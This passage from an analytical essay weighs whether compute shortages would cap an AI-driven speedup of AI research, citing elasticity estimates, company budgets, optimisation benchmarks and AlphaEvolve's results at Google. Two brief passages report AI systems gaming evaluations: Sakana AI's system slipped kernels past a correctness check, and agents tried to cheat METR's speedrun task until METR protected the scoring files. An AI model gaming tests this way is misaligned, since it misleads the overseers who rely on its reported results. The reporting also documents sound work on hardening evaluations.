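The first estimate also has problems. It falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, when only data from 2020 onwards are used. A different way of calculating chip prices gives 0.89, which is below 1, although with equal weights the resulting ceiling would still be more than 300 times today's pace. Developers also had reasons besides price to buy more chips, since they learned in these years that larger models work better and investors gave them the money to build them. If this growth in purchases coincided with falling computing prices, the regression would attribute it to the lower prices, and σ would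 be too high.

Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. Better statistical methods would probably not settle the matter, because there are fewer than 30 observations and the headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff. The answer depends on whether research needs computing power in general or runs of nearly frontier size.

### Where the chips go

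The ratio of one third comes from press reports that OpenAI spent 1 billion dollars on research computing and 3 billion on training in 2024. Epoch AI interprets the same figures differently. The 1 billion was an amortised cost, or one year's share of a larger bill. Epoch AI assumed the bill was spread over two years, which makes it 2 billion, and added it to the 3 billion because outsiders do not know how OpenAI separates training from research.

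Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final runs. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at 1.50 to 3 dollars per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of around 400 million dollars, most of the total for all final runs. That total is about a tenth of the 5 billion dollars. The share depends little on the guess about amortisation, since it would be 12 per cent with one year and 8 per cent with three. The spending figures are less certain because they come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024 and include a projection for the last quarter.

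On this accounting, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on its other research computing as on final runs, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed a third as much. An error in the ratio would affect their estimates of σ only if it changed from year to year, and the ratio has probably changed since. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had raised training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT model, but not with GPT-5.

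Final runs also took a minority of research computing at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, which published their accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Much of the difference between the two companies comes from the uncertain cost of training MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu put at between 5 and 51 million dollars. Without the Hailuo models, the share taken by final runs at MiniMax drops from 22.6 to about 12 per cent, level with Z.ai's. The 12 per cent figure is a lower bound, because the total still includes the experiments behind the video models.

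If most of this money is spent finding out which ideas work, companies that follow the leaders should need less of it. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs fits that prediction, but Z.ai's share does not. Three companies are too few to test it, and some of the spending outside final runs isn't for experiments.

Budgets can also show how much a little more labour or compute is worth. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends its research money efficiently, an input's share of the budget equals the percentage by which research effort rises for each extra 1 per cent of that input. Epoch AI has broken down the spending of three companies, in millions of dollars:

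| Company and period | Research and development compute | Staff | Staff as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4,100 | at most 2,900 | at most 41% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 142 | 48 | 25% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 183 | 72 | 28% |

With σ = 1, these shares are the exponents on labour, so ten times the labour would multiply research effort by 1.8 to 2.6. Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 gives a factor of 3.5. The budgets therefore suggest that labour matters less, relative to computing power, than his equation implies.

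The shares are rough. The staff figures include people who do no research, which makes labour look too important. On the other hand, a company that cannot hire good researchers fast enough will spend less on them than they are worth, and one that expects a chip shortage may buy more chips than its research needs now. The shares also do not give a value for σ, because they describe the effect of small changes from today's mix of inputs, not what would happen with a thousand times the labour.

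Compute probably makes up a growing share of these budgets. Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. This spending includes serving customers, but it grew about fourfold a year, faster than the two- to threefold yearly growth in staff at leading companies from 2023 to 2025. This difference in growth fits both of Whitfill and Wu's versions, for the reasons given above.

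How a company divides its research chips between experiments and AI agents would be more informative. If experiments were the only bottleneck, moving chips to agents would be a mistake. OpenAI has moved some, and reports that the share going to coding agents rose 100-fold. But a 100-fold rise means that the share started at 1 per cent or less, so experiments may have lost very little.

### Smaller and better-chosen experiments

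Critics of the idea of a software intelligence explosion have borrowed values of σ from other industries. One study of American factories puts the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at about 0.7, which would limit software progress to about six times its present speed however many AI researchers a company had. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives economic estimates that correspond to a σ of roughly 0.45 to 0.87, which would limit progress to between about two and 100 times its present speed.

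Forethought replies that these estimates are weak evidence about AI research. In the studies behind them, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of thousands. The studies measure the effect of adding workers to a factory, but AI systems doing research could also become cleverer and faster. The median estimate from eight human AI researchers who answered a survey was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone in their field were as good as the best employee instead of the median one.

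Most of the studies also cover short periods. Over decades, industries reorganise around whichever input is plentiful, and estimates of σ are closer to 1. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise research within days or weeks. This is speculative, since some of the reorganising would require trial and error on the scarce chips.

The more direct reply is that abundant labour could get more out of those chips. Researchers could test ideas on smaller models, design each experiment to answer more questions, stop unpromising runs early and tune all the code. A washing-machine factory with too many workers has few comparable options. Forethought therefore finds a ceiling below ten times today's speed implausible and one below 30 times doubtful, and it concludes that σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1. This range rests on conversations with AI researchers about how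 high the ceiling could be. By the same reasoning, a ceiling of five times today's speed implies a σ of about 0.7.

Forethought says the exact value of σ within its range hardly matters until labour has grown to about 100,000 times today's level, but the table suggests it matters sooner. At 1,000 times the labour, research effort is 32 times today's with σ = 1 and only 10 times with σ = 0.83. Both would be large accelerations, but the gap matters for forecasting the first year after full automation. Forethought's overall estimate is a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware.

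The production function may also be the wrong model of AI research. In it, the scarcest input limits progress, but a developer needs only one way to improve AI that uses few chips. Better data might be one, and so might better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. But nobody has shown that either could sustain progress by itself for years.

### Ideas that fail only at large scale

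Smaller experiments help only if their results hold for large models, and sometimes they do not. The mistake in Kaplan and colleagues' scaling rule became expensive only on large runs, and strict data filtering helps small models more than large ones. An AI system that ran a million tiny experiments could collect many improvements that fail in large models and discover this only in a final run that takes months.

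The Kaplan case is also somewhat encouraging, because Hoffmann and colleagues found the error by fitting curves to hundreds of runs that were mostly far smaller than Chinchilla itself. They could see it in the trend across sizes, though not in any single small run. Running experiments at several scales takes more computing power than running them at one, but still far less than testing every idea at full size.

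Whitfill and Wu's second version includes a term for this. If researchers can extrapolate reliably from runs a thousandth of the frontier size, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. They treat this factor as constant, so it does not affect σ or the conditions for an explosion. Forethought's argument holds only if the factor keeps growing. If AI systems learned to extrapolate from a thousandth of the frontier size and later from a millionth, a fixed stock of chips could run more and more useful experiments. If they improved only once, research would speed up once and then hit a higher ceiling.

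Better algorithms might make some of the extra experiments possible. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A developer that uses the gain to build a more capable frontier model loses this benefit if its experiments have to match the new model's capability, because the frontier training run and the experiments then need as much compute as before. The developer could instead hold its frontier model at one level of capability for a while and use the saved compute for research.

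Forethought also argues from history that frontier-sized experiments cannot be essential. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips, so the world can run fewer such experiments than before, yet software progress did not slow down. Cunningham and colleagues cite recent growth rates of four- to fivefold a year for training runs and 3.3-fold for chips. At those rates, the number of possible experiments falls by a factor of 2.6 to 8 in five years. If σ were zero, software progress should have slowed about as much. The published trends are too imprecise to exclude a moderate slowdown, but an eightfold one would be hard to reconcile with recent estimates of several-fold progress a year. This is decent evidence against a σ of zero and weak evidence against 0.7, since the companies were also hiring quickly.

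### More experiments from the same chips

Work on infrastructure directly eases the shortage of computing power, because faster code lets researchers run more experiments per chip without having to extrapolate from smaller ones. A sceptic who believes that chips hold back research should value this work more than someone who thinks labour can replace chips. Suppose a company already has 1,000 times today's research labour and new kernels let it run 20 per cent more experiments. Research effort then rises by 19 per cent if σ is 0.71, by nearly 10 per cent if it is 1, and by only 0.3 per cent if it is 2.58.

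If AI does all the research labour on the same chips, kernels that speed up both experiments and AI researchers by 20 per cent raise both inputs by 20 per cent. Research effort then also rises by 20 per cent, whatever the value of the elasticity σ.

In either case, saving computing power eases the constraint by no more than the amount saved. With σ at 0.71, research effort can reach at most 5.7 times today's level. Raising utilisation from 30 per cent to the theoretical limit of 100 would raise that maximum to about 19 times. After that, only more chips or experiments that need less computing power could raise it further. The stock of chips grows by about the same factor in a year without any help from AI.

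Experiments probably have more room for improvement than final runs, because they keep chips less busy. If they average 15 per cent utilisation, the theoretical limit is a 6.7-fold gain instead of 3.3-fold. Much of that gain would have to come from outside the kernels, because faster matrix multiplication doesn't help when a job has crashed overnight and is waiting for an engineer to restart it.

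## Tests of AI on optimisation tasks

The improvements still possible in experiments and serving matter here only if AI systems can find them. Researchers can test this directly, because a program can check whether a code change works and measure how much time it saves.

### Try, measure, keep

Suppose a model scales every number in a one-gigabyte array, then sets any negative results to zero. In the original code, each of these two operations has its own kernel, which reads the array from the chip's main memory and writes the result back. The chip therefore moves four gigabytes, which takes 1.33 milliseconds at three terabytes a second. The arithmetic takes almost no time.

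An AI agent working on this code might write a single kernel that performs both steps on each number before writing it back. A test program runs the old and new versions on random inputs and rejects the new one if the outputs differ by more than rounding error. It then times both over a few hundred runs. The merged kernel moves only two gigabytes, so it should take about 0.67 milliseconds. If it does, the agent keeps it as the new starting point, looks at the measurements and tries another change, such as dividing the array differently among the chip's processors. If the kernel fails the test or runs slower, the agent goes back to the previous version. Each round takes seconds or minutes, and no person has to judge the code.

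The same property helps developers train the model, because automatic checks make a task a natural target for reinforcement learning, as Epoch AI notes.

An unreliable model is also useful when its solutions are easy to check. In RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks that METR published in 2024, most of the agents' solutions scored close to zero, meaning that they did not improve on the reference solution. But the agents submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as human experts and occasionally found very good ones. On the kernel task, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each found a different solution that beat those of all nine experts. Initial results on KernelBench, a set of 250 kernel tasks that Stanford researchers published in early 2025, were also mostly poor. The best models matched the speed of PyTorch, the standard programming library for AI, on fewer than a fifth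 of the tasks.

AI systems have since beaten specialists on harder kernels. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, describe a January 2026 result on a kernel used in AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. An AI system, TTT-Discover, produced a version over 15 per cent faster than the best human one. The expert kernel engineers who had set the task called its strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better".

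### From 3 times faster to 52

Anthropic has given successive models the same task, which is to make a small language model train as fast as possible on an ordinary processor, without AI chips. The score is the average speedup over the code Anthropic supplies. Jack Clark, in *Automating AI Research*, lists the results:

| Model | Date | Average speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2.9× |
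| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16.5× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 30× |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 52× |

For comparison, Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, writes that a human researcher would be expected to need four to eight hours to reach 4×. The researcher would keep making progress after eight hours, so this doesn't show that the AI is 13 times as good. If every further factor of four took as long as the first, a person would reach 52× in 11 to 23 hours. It would probably take longer, since the easy changes come first, but Clark's comparison doesn't include a human time for 52×.

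Within a year, Anthropic's models went from achieving less than a person does in a working day to achieving far more. METR added much longer tasks to its own tests in November 2026 and found that some AI abilities were still improving exponentially, with coding ahead of work that needs judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. It is still unclear how far such scores apply to code that experts have already tuned.

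### How a speedup can mislead

Large speedups are easy to get when the starting code is slow. One of the biggest on AlgoTune, a benchmark of numerical programs, was 142×, on a problem about how well the points of a network are connected. Cunningham and Shetty explain that the AI replaced plain Python with calls to a standard library for fast linear algebra. That is a real improvement, but it is one of the first things an experienced programmer would try, and frontier models do not run on unoptimised Python.

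Other reported speedups are not real. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that it said made common AI operations 10 to 100 times faster. Outside programmers soon found that some of the results were wrong. The company acknowledged that its system had exploited a fault in how the evaluation code handled memory, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. An automatic loop keeps whatever scores best, so it will keep code that exploits a fault in the test as readily as code that is actually faster.

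METR (2026) set AI agents to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Agents tried to cheat on early versions of the task, so METR moved the clock and the scoring into files the agents could not edit. Before the clock starts, a program checks that the model is untrained, in case an agent loaded a trained one during set-up. The agent's code must output the model's raw predictions, and a protected program calculates the loss from them so that an agent cannot report a made-up loss.

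Some models also had prior knowledge of later improvements in METR's first runs, which started from a speedrun record set in November 2024. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would "apply known speedrun improvements". METR set those runs aside and started again from a March 2026 record. When asked, none of the models could name any later records.

Noise produced false gains even without cheating. Training times vary from run to run, so an agent that tries hundreds of variants and keeps the fastest will select some that were fast only by chance. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress on the speedrun, but the gains disappeared when METR reran their final code.

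### The expenditure horizon

A genuine speedup may still cost too much, so METR compares what an agent and a person achieve for the same money. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two make equal progress from the same starting point. The agent is better value only below that budget.

Finding this point requires an estimate of what human progress costs. METR interviewed two leading contributors to the speedrun about six of their records. They spent about 142 hours on improvements totalling 9.8 per cent, or 14 hours for each 1 per cent. METR also had an AI model estimate the work behind every record from its code and discussion. These estimates came to 10 hours for each 1 per cent, but they were too low for the six records that METR could check, so METR multiplied the estimates by 1.58. The result was 16 hours for each 1 per cent, or about 2,500 dollars at 150 dollars an hour.

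METR then tested six AI models on the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. Each agent had 32 Nvidia H100 chips and could spend up to 10,000 dollars over five days. When an agent claimed progress, METR reran its solution at least 40 times. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had a horizon of zero, and the other four models had horizons of 600 to 3,300 dollars. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, cutting the training time by a total of about 1.5 per cent, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1 per cent, which is roughly a second in each case.

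The horizon depends heavily on the price of human work, as METR's alternative figures show:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the human cost changes the horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 by a factor of 120. The gain is much better established. Dividing each horizon in the lower two rows by the human cost gives a gain of 1.3 to 1.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.9 per cent for GPT-5.5, because by then both agents had nearly stopped improving. The 14,400-dollar figure is also more than METR spent on any run, so it relies on extending the curve.

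The costs are not quite comparable either, because the human figure leaves out computing, while experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of most agents' spending. METR gave the agents constant access to all 32 chips, which they probably used wastefully. The two contributors spent only 3,000 to 4,000 dollars each on chips across all their records, and one said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". METR expects that a thriftier set-up would make the agents cheaper without adding much to their final gains.

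The agents found different kinds of improvement. GPT-5.5 timed the steps of the training run, noticed a delay in preparing the data and rewrote that part of the code, for a gain of about 0.4 per cent. The contest's maintainer liked this change best, and it is infrastructure work in the strict sense. Claude Opus 4.8 got most of its gain by giving the last stage of training a larger share of the steps, so that the whole run needed about 60 fewer. But the agents spent most of their effort adjusting settings, and the maintainer called their changes "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 produced around 650 variants, many of them small changes to the same few numbers.

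Some changes were too specific to the contest's target to be useful elsewhere. For instance, GPT-5.5 stopped updating part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the goal. The maintainer would have accepted about 70 per cent of the ideas. Those ideas accounted for roughly 60 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8's speedup and 50 per cent of GPT-5.5's, or useful gains of about 0.9 and 0.5 per cent respectively.

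METR estimates that by April 2026 people had put 1,650 hours of work, worth about $250,000, into the contest. Even the longest central horizon is small by comparison, and METR concludes that agents working alone have had little effect on progress in the speedrun. People working with AI may do considerably better. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) reports a pilot in which participants used either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5 and had eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight. The pilot compared two AI models, so it does not measure how much faster either group was than people working without AI.

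In the speedrun, the human work behind each 1 per cent gain hardly changed as the training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half, which somewhat surprisingly suggests that ideas were not getting much harder to find. In Jones's equation this corresponds to a β close to zero, which would make the returns to research very high. METR doubts that this pattern would hold over a wider range. Most of the early records had cost far less, around 200 dollars for each 1 per cent gain, but they used ideas that other people had already paid to develop.

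### Low apples and high ones

Cunningham and Shetty argue that even if an agent can beat a person over the first 3,000 dollars of spending, running it ten times would not give ten times the benefit, because the first run would already have found the improvements within the agent's ability. They compare the agent to a robot that picks fruit faster than a person but reaches only the lower branches. A second robot of the same height would have nothing left to pick.

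In their model, an agent can find a share λ of all the possible improvements, while a human can find any of them. Spending on human and agent effort is x_H and x_A, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds what is left:

share remaining = λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

The λ term covers the improvements within the agent's reach, which both kinds of effort reduce. Only human effort reduces the rest. Suppose the agent can reach 40 per cent of the improvements and finds them ten times as fast for the same money, so that λ is 0.4, r_H is 1 and r_A is 10. Working alone, each would find:

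| Spending (arbitrary units) | Agent | Human |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 35% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 39% |
| 1 | 40% | 63% |
| 2 | 40% | 86% |

The expenditure horizon in this example is about 0.5. A sensible company would switch from the agent to people well before that, once another dollar spent on the agent brings no more improvement than another dollar spent on people. Here that happens after 0.18 units of spending, when the agent has found a third of all the improvements. People would have needed 0.41 units to find as many, so the agent has saved 0.23 units. A single generation of agents therefore gives a company a head start but doesn't change the rate at which people make progress afterwards.

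Successive generations of models could still raise the rate of progress. A more capable model finds improvements that earlier ones could not, which brings another jump, and if new models come often enough, the jumps merge into faster growth. For progress to sustain itself, each doubling of the agents' time horizon would have to improve their optimisation work enough to produce more than one doubling in the next generation. Whether it does depends on how many improvements are just beyond the agents' current abilities, which nobody knows. Human discoveries can also create new work for agents, which the simple model leaves out.

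The model explains why results depend so heavily on the starting code. An agent makes fast progress on code that nobody has tuned, but stops well short of the best human version. It gains less on code that people have tuned but ends up with a better final version, and it finds almost nothing to improve in code that a similar agent has already tuned. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on his nanochat training program for two days. It tried about 700 changes, kept about 20 and cut the time needed to reach GPT-2's level by around 11 per cent. METR's agents gained at most 1.5 per cent on the speedrun code, which had already been through 78 records, including some that AI systems had helped to set. These results fit the pattern, although the AI models and tasks differ.

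Cunningham and Shetty are less sure how much today's agents can achieve. They estimate that an agent's improvements to frontier algorithms are worth about a week of professional work in one passage, and about a month in another. METR's best result on the speedrun was worth 3,300 dollars, or 22 hours of work.

They also assume that people find easy and hard improvements at the same rate. Engineers usually start with the easy ones, so a mature program may have less left for an agent to improve than the model implies. But improvements that are easy for an agent may be hard for people. One AI system, Station, found that the speedrun's compiled code had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

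AI systems had helped to set four speedrun records by April 2026, including Station's. In *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*, METR (2026) classified each record by how original its idea was and put all four in the two lower classes, shallow and moderate. One of them, by a system called Locus, merged operations much like the kernel in the example above and saved about 0.9 per cent of the training time. But a random sample of recent human records would look similar. Each of the four is also credited to a person, and public information doesn't show how much that person directed the work or how many attempts failed.

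Shallow work may be enough to keep AI advancing. Clark argues that AI advances mainly because people enlarge a working system, see what breaks and fix it, which seldom takes a radical idea. METR's classification gives this some support, since shallow and moderate ideas produced a 21-fold speedup in the contest and deeper ones only about 1.5-fold. However, many of the shallow records depended on hard work done elsewhere. One contributor gained 30 per cent just by switching to a new PyTorch tool for the Transformer's central operation, which other engineers had built. AI that finds every easy improvement would still depend on someone to do the hard work that makes new ones possible.

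### Where nobody can time the answer

Research also involves deciding which problem to work on, and no program can score that in a few seconds. PostTrainBench comes closer to testing this, because the agent chooses its own data and method. It receives a small language model that has had only pre-training and has to improve the model's score on a given benchmark. According to Clark, the best agents scored 25 to 28 per cent in April 2026, while the versions that professional teams had released scored 51 per cent. The agents had a slight advantage, because they could aim at one benchmark at a time while the professionals were making models for general use.

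METR has also tried tasks that only people can score. In one, AI models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, they designed new tests of AI, which METR's researchers scored. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. Yet METR rates the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The bar is presumably a little lower than what METR would use in its own work. So judgement is improving too, but from a much lower level, and METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

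OpenAI similarly reports that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. METR's tasks are less difficult and easier to check, so difficulty alone may explain part of the gap. If most of the gap comes from the lack of an automatic check, AI could become excellent at tuning kernels and still depend on people to decide what to train next. Those decisions would then continue to limit progress, even as each experiment got cheaper.

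### From a benchmark to a production stack

A company that trains frontier models has already paid engineers to find the obvious savings, so a 52-fold speedup on untuned code does not show how much AI could save it. METR's 1 to 1.5 per cent is a better guide for heavily tuned code, although the speedrun uses eight chips and a very small model. New hardware brings back many easy improvements, and AI could be especially valuable then by shortening the months a new chip spends running below its potential. Clark mentions several projects that use language models to write kernels, including one for Huawei's Ascend chips.

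The effect on a whole system also depends on how much time the improved part takes. If a kernel takes up 4 per cent of a training run's time, making it twice as fast saves 2 per cent, and no improvement to it can save more than 4 per cent. Benchmarks usually time a kernel alone, so their scores don't reflect its share of the run. Most of them don't cover problems that arise only when thousands of chips work together, such as chips waiting for each other or failing in the middle of a run. A test that takes a minute may also miss a small numerical error that builds up over weeks of training.

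Production code also has to be maintainable by other engineers. Maintainers of well-known software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming benchmark, according to a March 2026 summary in METR's *Notes*. A kernel that does best on a benchmark can likewise be unsuitable for production, for example because it works only for the array sizes in the test. Engineers then have to review it, generalise it and keep it working as the model changes, which reduces the kernel's net savings.

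## Results from AI used on working AI infrastructure

By spring 2024 Google was running a scheduling rule written by an AI system, AlphaEvolve, in its data centres, so the oldest result from working infrastructure is more than two years old. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) explains how the AI system works and describes four uses of it on Google's infrastructure.

### How AlphaEvolve works

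An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change and writes a function that scores any version of the program. The first version can be very crude, as long as it runs.

AlphaEvolve then works in a loop. It takes a program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others for inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores. A language model proposes edits to the program. AlphaEvolve applies them, runs the scoring function and stores promising new programs in the database, where they can be edited further. Improvements accumulate over many rounds.

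AlphaEvolve keeps many versions of a program so that it can combine ideas from several of them, whereas the agent in the earlier kernel example kept only its fastest. When Novikov and his co-authors gave the model the original program every time instead, results on two mathematical problems got clearly worse. Results on one of those problems also got worse when they replaced the usual mix of the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro with a single small language model. Improving Gemini should therefore improve AlphaEvolve, and this is one link in the feedback loop.

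AlphaEvolve needs thousands of proposals, while its 2023 predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions. Engineers can therefore use much more computing per test, around 100 hours. Tests that use less computing run first to filter out faulty programs.

### Four changes at Google

Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns each job to a machine with enough free processor capacity and memory. Poor choices strand resources, because a machine that has run out of memory can't take another job even if half its processor cores are idle. AlphaEvolve's rule ranks the machines that have room for a job:

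score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job needs, and m is the share of its free memory. The last two terms lower the score when c and m differ. Suppose a job needs 4 cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 8 cores and 16 gigabytes free scores −3, and one with 5 cores and 64 gigabytes free scores about −7.5, so the job goes to the first machine. On the second, it would have left one free core and 56 gigabytes of memory that few jobs could use.

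Google developed the rule in a simulator, tested it on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not seen, and then measured the effect across all its data centres. The rule recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. This is the best-supported of the four results, but it may matter least for AI. The rule balances only processors and memory, and Novikov and colleagues don't report how much of the recovered capacity consists of AI chips or goes to AI work.

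The second change was to a kernel used in training Gemini. Chips multiply large matrices in tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices, the chip's memory and the operations that run alongside. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for choosing the tiles. The rule affects only how the chip divides up the work, so it could not make the answers wrong. The team collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, optimised the rule on half of them and tested it on the other half. The kernel ran 23 per cent faster on average with AlphaEvolve's rule than with the one Google's experts had written, and this cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

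AlphaEvolve also sped up a FlashAttention kernel by 32 per cent and the code that prepares its inputs and outputs by 15 per cent. It did this by editing the compiler's output, which engineers rarely touch. Both speedups apply to one configuration of one widely used model running on GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common type of AI chip). Human experts confirmed that the new code was correct for all possible inputs, but AlphaEvolve's developers present the work as something compilers could adopt later and report no savings from production.

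The last change removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chip, the TPU (Tensor Processing Unit). Google's designers checked it and included it in an upcoming chip. However, the software that turns the design into a physical circuit independently removed the same bits, so the finished chip would probably have been much the same without AlphaEvolve.

### Why 23 per cent becomes 1 per cent

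Amdahl's law gives the effect of speeding up one part of a process. If the part takes a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the whole process becomes S times as fast:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Google did not publish f for its kernel, but the other two numbers imply it. If 23 per cent faster means that s is 1.23, the kernel's running time fell by 18.7 per cent. For that to save 1 per cent overall, the kernel must have taken up about 5.3 per cent of training time. If the 23 per cent is instead a cut in running time, f is 4.3 per cent. The two published figures are consistent on either reading, and even an infinitely fast version of this kernel could have shortened training by only about 5 per cent.

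Some optimisation systems use this law to decide where to work. The agent in *AutoKernel* (2026) prioritises kernels by their share of the running time. It moves on from a kernel after doubling its speed, reaching 90 per cent of the chip's peak, spending two hours or failing five times in a row.

### Savings measured in days

A saving of 1 per cent shortens a 100-day training run to 99 days. If the company uses the spare day for more training, it gets about 1 per cent more training compute. If better methods triple algorithmic efficiency every year, they deliver the same benefit in about three days (ln 1.01 / ln 3 = 0.009 years). The table lists the equivalent times for other savings and for tenfold yearly growth. These conversions are calculated from published savings and growth rates, and Google does not report its results this way.

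| One-time saving | Worth at 3× a year | Worth at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% of computing capacity | 2.3 days | 1.1 days |
| 1% of training time | 3.3 days | 1.6 days |
| All 5.3% of training time spent in one kernel | 18 days | 9 days |
| Doubling of utilisation | 7.6 months | 3.6 months |

The scheduling rule recovers 0.7 per cent of capacity every day, but the two-day gain in progress happens only once. The first row also rests on the generous assumption that all the recovered capacity helps AI. The values in the middle column fall by more than half if the comparison is with effective compute, which grows through chip purchases as well as better methods.

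Small savings would add up to much more if they continued steadily. If AI cut training time by 1 per cent every week, training would be 1.7 times as fast after a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is nearly half as much progress as a year of threefold growth. But if the whole gain came from better utilisation, a company that started at 30 per cent would reach about 50 per cent after one year and 85 per cent after two, and would reach the theoretical limit a few months later.

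### Results since 2025

Google has not published a second figure for Gemini's training time. Google DeepMind's follow-up a year later, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), lists other improvements. AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for what to keep in a cache, a job that had taken people months. It cut the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes for each request by 20 per cent, and it suggested compiler changes that reduced the storage that software takes up by nearly 9 per cent. These improvements are useful to a company of Google's size, but database writes and program sizes have little to do with how fast a model trains.

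Other companies report far larger gains in training speed. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models, and Schrödinger, which makes software for drug and materials research, sped up training and inference about fourfold for the models it uses to simulate molecules. These companies had probably tuned their code much less than Google had. In the benchmark results, too, agents gained most on code that experts had not yet optimised. This suggests that such tools help companies behind the frontier more than those at it. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview of AlphaEvolve for Google Cloud customers, and the service became generally available in July 2026.

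Meta has a system that writes kernels for the types of AI chip in its data centres. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports speedups of 1.5 to 2 times on production workloads and a drop in development time from weeks to hours. In one case the system merged a matrix multiplication with the step that rescales its results, much as in the earlier example. An expert might well have thought of merging them, but finding tile sizes that worked for all the shapes in production would have taken a lot of trial and error. As with Google's kernel, the saving for a whole system would be smaller.

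OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports the largest published saving for a whole system. GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model in summer 2026, rewrote production kernels, and this work reduced the total cost of serving models by 20 per cent. The figure covers all of serving, so it does not need to be scaled down with Amdahl's law.

GPT-5.6 Sol also improved its own draft model. In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks all the guesses at once, which is faster than generating tokens one at a time. GPT-5.6 Sol ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's size and structure. It also launched and monitored the draft model's training, and stepped in when hardware failed or training became unstable. This work made token generation more than 15 per cent more efficient.

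If serving is 20 per cent cheaper, the same budget can run 25 per cent more AI researchers. By Greenblatt's equation, that would speed up software progress by up to 13 per cent if AI did all the research labour. If inference efficiency triples every year, roughly the rate in the open-weight price data, the saving equals about two and a half months of progress. It is much larger than Google's 1 per cent, but it came from serving, where companies may have had more left to improve. OpenAI also gives no starting point, so the saving might include improvements that its engineers would otherwise have made a few weeks later.

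### Faster chip design

Google now regularly uses AlphaEvolve to help design its next TPUs. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, describes one AI-proposed circuit as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went directly into the chip. Google DeepMind does not say how much power or area the circuit saves.

OpenAI reports in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (2026) that its models optimised circuits in Jalapeño, its first custom inference chip, and describes similar work with the chip company AMD. According to Ferreira (2026), in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, AMD's design improved by 14 per cent on a combined measure of power, performance and area. The companies reportedly completed a year's worth of development in less than five months. The 14 per cent gain may not mean a faster chip, since it could come from lower power use or a smaller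 area.

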